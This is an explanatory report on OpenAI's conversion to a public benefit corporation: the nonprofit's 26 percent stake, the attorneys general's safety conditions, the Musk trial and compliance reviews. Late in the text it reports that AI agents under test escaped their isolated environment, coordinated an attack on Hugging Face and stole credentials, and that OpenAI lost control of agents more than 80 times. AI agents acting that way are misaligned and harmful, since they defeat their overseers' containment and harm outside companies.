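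OpenAI did not put a figure on the nonprofit's shares until 11 September, when Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that they would be worth more than $100 billion. Taylor also wrote that the nonprofit would keep control. By then OpenAI had reached a non-binding agreement with Microsoft, which had not approved the restructuring in May.

The $100 billion was more than the payment Weissman had suggested four months earlier, and his figure assumed the company would leave the nonprofit's control altogether. But OpenAI's estimated valuation had since risen from $300 billion to $500 billion, so the sum was a fifth of the company's estimated value.

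Whether a fifth was a fair exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps on investors' and employees' returns add up to $500 billion, and leave aside the nonprofit's own capped stake. If OpenAI paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps, but $80 billion as the owner of a fifth of the shares. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4.5 trillion under the caps, but $1 trillion from its shares. In this example, the two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount if OpenAI pays out $625 billion. The nonprofit is therefore better off with ordinary shares if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse off if AGI produces the enormous profits that the caps were meant for.

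The day after Taylor's statement, Weissman wrote to both attorneys general in Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, urging them to reject the plan. He argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between OpenAI's value with the caps and without them, which might well exceed $100 billion. This test is sensible because part of what investors gained from removing the caps would come from the charity. But Weissman had no estimate of OpenAI's value with the caps, and OpenAI had not published one.

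He also warned of a "double level of unaccountability". The nonprofit would control the company and probably be its largest shareholder, so outside shareholders could do little to discipline the managers, and he did not expect the nonprofit to discipline them either. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's lobbying for federal law to override state AI regulation, and reports about Merge Labs, a new company that would develop brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI's venture arm was to fund Merge Labs, and Altman was helping to found it while he sat on the nonprofit's board. The deal was not final, and neither example shows that the nonprofit's directors had objected and been overruled. But both raise the question of how independently those directors would use a $100 billion endowment, which is why Weissman wanted the shares to go to other charities.

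For the open letter's organizers, the most important part of Taylor's statement was his promise that the PBC's charter and governance would establish that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". Directors might then no longer be free to trade the delayed model's safety against $3 billion in sales. But "guided by" is weaker than the LLC's rule that the mission takes precedence, and the promise covered only safety decisions. How far the promise restricted directors would depend on the wording that the attorneys general accepted in October.

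## What did the attorneys general obtain, and has it held?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 on two main conditions. The nonprofit would keep choosing the company's directors, and those directors would consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. A year later, OpenAI had kept most of the terms that outsiders could check. But outsiders still knew little about how the nonprofit used its powers, and in November 2026 California sued the nonprofit and the company over a cyberattack that OpenAI's models had carried out.

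### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI made 20 commitments, nearly all of them to both California and Delaware. Its commitments to California are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day.

The most important commitment is that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation now requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against shareholders' interests. In the earlier example, where developers want six more months to test a finished model, the directors would have to ignore the $3 billion in lost sales. This requirement is much stronger than Bret Taylor's promise in September that the mission would guide safety decisions.

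The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's, though he can attend the PBC's board meetings.

On other matters, such as lobbying, the directors again balance competing interests. The boundary is therefore important, but OpenAI has not publicly explained where it lies. The committee's authority comes partly from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not released.

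As long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares called Class N, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and the PBC needs its written approval to change the mission or sell the company. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and keep these powers.

Selling its shares would still weaken the nonprofit's position. Ordinary shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit owns 26 percent, removing a director it supports would take about 90 percent of the other shareholders' votes. If the nonprofit had no shares, it would take only two-thirds.

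California's memorandum requires the nonprofit to give Rob Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or accepts weaker Class N rights. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the plan, but he can't veto a change of control and would have to go to court to stop one.

Two older safeguards are gone. The 2019 structure reserved AGI for the nonprofit, which now has no separate right to govern it, and Microsoft's license no longer excludes AGI. The PBC must publish OpenAI's Charter, which includes the promise to assist a safety-conscious rival close to AGI. Not For Private Gain welcomed the requirement but noted that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company.

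### Was 26 percent a fair price?

The nonprofit received a 26 percent stake in the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors got the remaining 47 percent, according to Dev Newsletter's *State of OpenAI 2026* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

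A simple model, which is only illustrative, shows what the nonprofit gave up for its shares. Suppose the caps on investors' returns total C, and OpenAI eventually pays out V. Under the caps, the nonprofit receives nothing until V exceeds C, and then receives V − C. With 26 percent of the shares, it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when:

V − C = 0.26V

V = C ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

The shares are better for the nonprofit than the caps only if the payout is below the break-even point. In the earlier example, with caps of $500 billion, raising the nonprofit's share from a fifth to 26 percent moves that point from $625 billion to about $676 billion. A payout of $5 trillion would give the nonprofit $1.3 trillion from its shares, compared with $4.5 trillion under the caps.

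OpenAI has not published its caps, so the value of C is unknown. The model also leaves out the nonprofit's capped stake in the old company, which press reports put at about 2 percent in 2023. It does not account for timing, although the nonprofit can sell shares long before any profits above the caps would arrive. And it assumes that OpenAI would earn the same amount with or without the caps, although the company said it could not raise enough money with them.

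New investors complicate the comparison further. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money went to new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell to about 22.3 percent, though its value rose to about $190 billion. Under the old structure, their investment would have increased C.

The model's largest omission is a warrant that entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The warrant would help in the cases where the nonprofit's ordinary shares fall furthest short of what it would have received under the caps, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. If the payout were $5 trillion, the nonprofit would need 90 percent of the company to match its old claim under caps of $500 billion, or 40 percent under caps of $3 trillion. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the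 warrant would reward the nonprofit for favoring speed over caution.

Bonta agreed not to object, relying partly on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Jennings went further and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They argue that a court or regulator could still make OpenAI hand over more shares. Moelis's role weakens their complaint, but Jennings did not give the firm's valuation when she announced her decision, so the public can't judge whether the price was fair.

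### Reactions to the settlement

In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had won "concessions that ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Jennings said a "long and intensive negotiation" had put safety first. OpenAI expected the nonprofit to become the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

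The open letter's organizers called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". They valued the mission-only rule most. They regretted that the nonprofit no longer managed the business directly and that profit could still compete with the mission on matters other than safety and security.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, which had wanted the nonprofit dissolved, was harsher. He called the nonprofit's control of the company "illusory" and repeated his complaint from May that it had never restrained the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In a CalMatters article carried by LAist, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which had wanted the assets to go to an independent charity, complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

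The attorneys general in effect chose the open letter's remedy over the petitioners'. They left the assets and the power with OpenAI's existing directors and tried to place tighter constraints on those directors.

### The Musk trial

The charitable trust claim reached a jury in Elon Musk's federal suit. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Sam Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued too late.

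According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jury in Musk's suit stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which concerned the statute of limitations, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, Fortune (2026) reported.

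OpenAI argued that any harm had occurred before cut-off dates ranging from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. The verdict therefore depended on Musk's delay in suing and doesn't settle whether a state could bring the same claim. Bonta had also reserved his rights in other litigation when he signed the memorandum.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said the case was "creating a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. But the ruling was about a missed deadline, so it sets no precedent on what charities may do with their assets. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the judge saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. It is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal.

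### The first year under the agreements

The trial also produced the best evidence so far of how the nonprofit uses its powers. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This counts against Weissman's view that control is illusory, although the public does not know why the committee wanted the delays or whether both requests came after the restructuring.

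Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less encouraging account. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives a nonprofit committee final authority on safety.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of all 20 commitments:

| Status | Number | Examples |
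|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit appoints PBC directors; its committee can halt a release |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI meets the attorneys general regularly; directors train in their separate duties |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety; the nonprofit gets the resources it needs; most PBC directors are independent |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
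| Uncertain | 1 | The PBC has three committees made up only of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board; the PBC publishes an annual report |

The reviewers had seen no sign of a breach of the eight "presumed" commitments, but they had little information either way. Their doubts about the mission-only rule came from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing models in a supposedly isolated environment. About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate with one another, and around 700 took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

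OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI realized that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The incident shows poor safety management, but not necessarily a breach of the mission-only rule. That rule governs what directors consider, and it is unclear whether any of these decisions reached either board. If none did, the nonprofit's right of approval may be of little use during testing, when the committee depends on managers to tell it what has gone wrong.

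The committee also consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1 percent of its assets, while private foundations must generally pay out 5 percent a year.

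### Overlapping boards

The memorandum gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who did not also sit on the PBC's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, executives at banks that are OpenAI customers, to both boards.

On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he had also joined the safety committee and become a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. California's terms require a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's clearly allow a newcomer.

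Christiano's appointment adds expertise where the nonprofit most needs it. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the PBC's board too, so the nonprofit can't dismiss a PBC director unless some of that director's colleagues agree.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It is unclear who publishes it, though its writers mention sending Bonta a letter in May 2026. The review cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the agreement. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. Those holdings create a conflict of interest but don't establish that OpenAI got a bad deal.

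The writers also accuse OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain judged the mission unchanged since the restructuring. Both could be right, because the agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not every version OpenAI publishes.

The PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission was due by late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it. OpenAI could use such a report to explain what the safety committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, and whether the nonprofit would keep its powers after a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks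 of its governance.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that Bonta's office had responded to their public records request by confirming an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They did not say what the investigation was about. The office later opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

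Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices.

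OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Although the nonprofit is a defendant, Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its charity law, so he could win without proving that any director put shareholders ahead of the mission. But he also alleges that OpenAI repeatedly chose growth over safety, and evidence of that could support a claim that its directors broke the mission-only rule. Neither state appears to have sued over the restructuring agreements. If Bonta did, under the memorandum the dispute would go to the San Francisco court where he filed this case.
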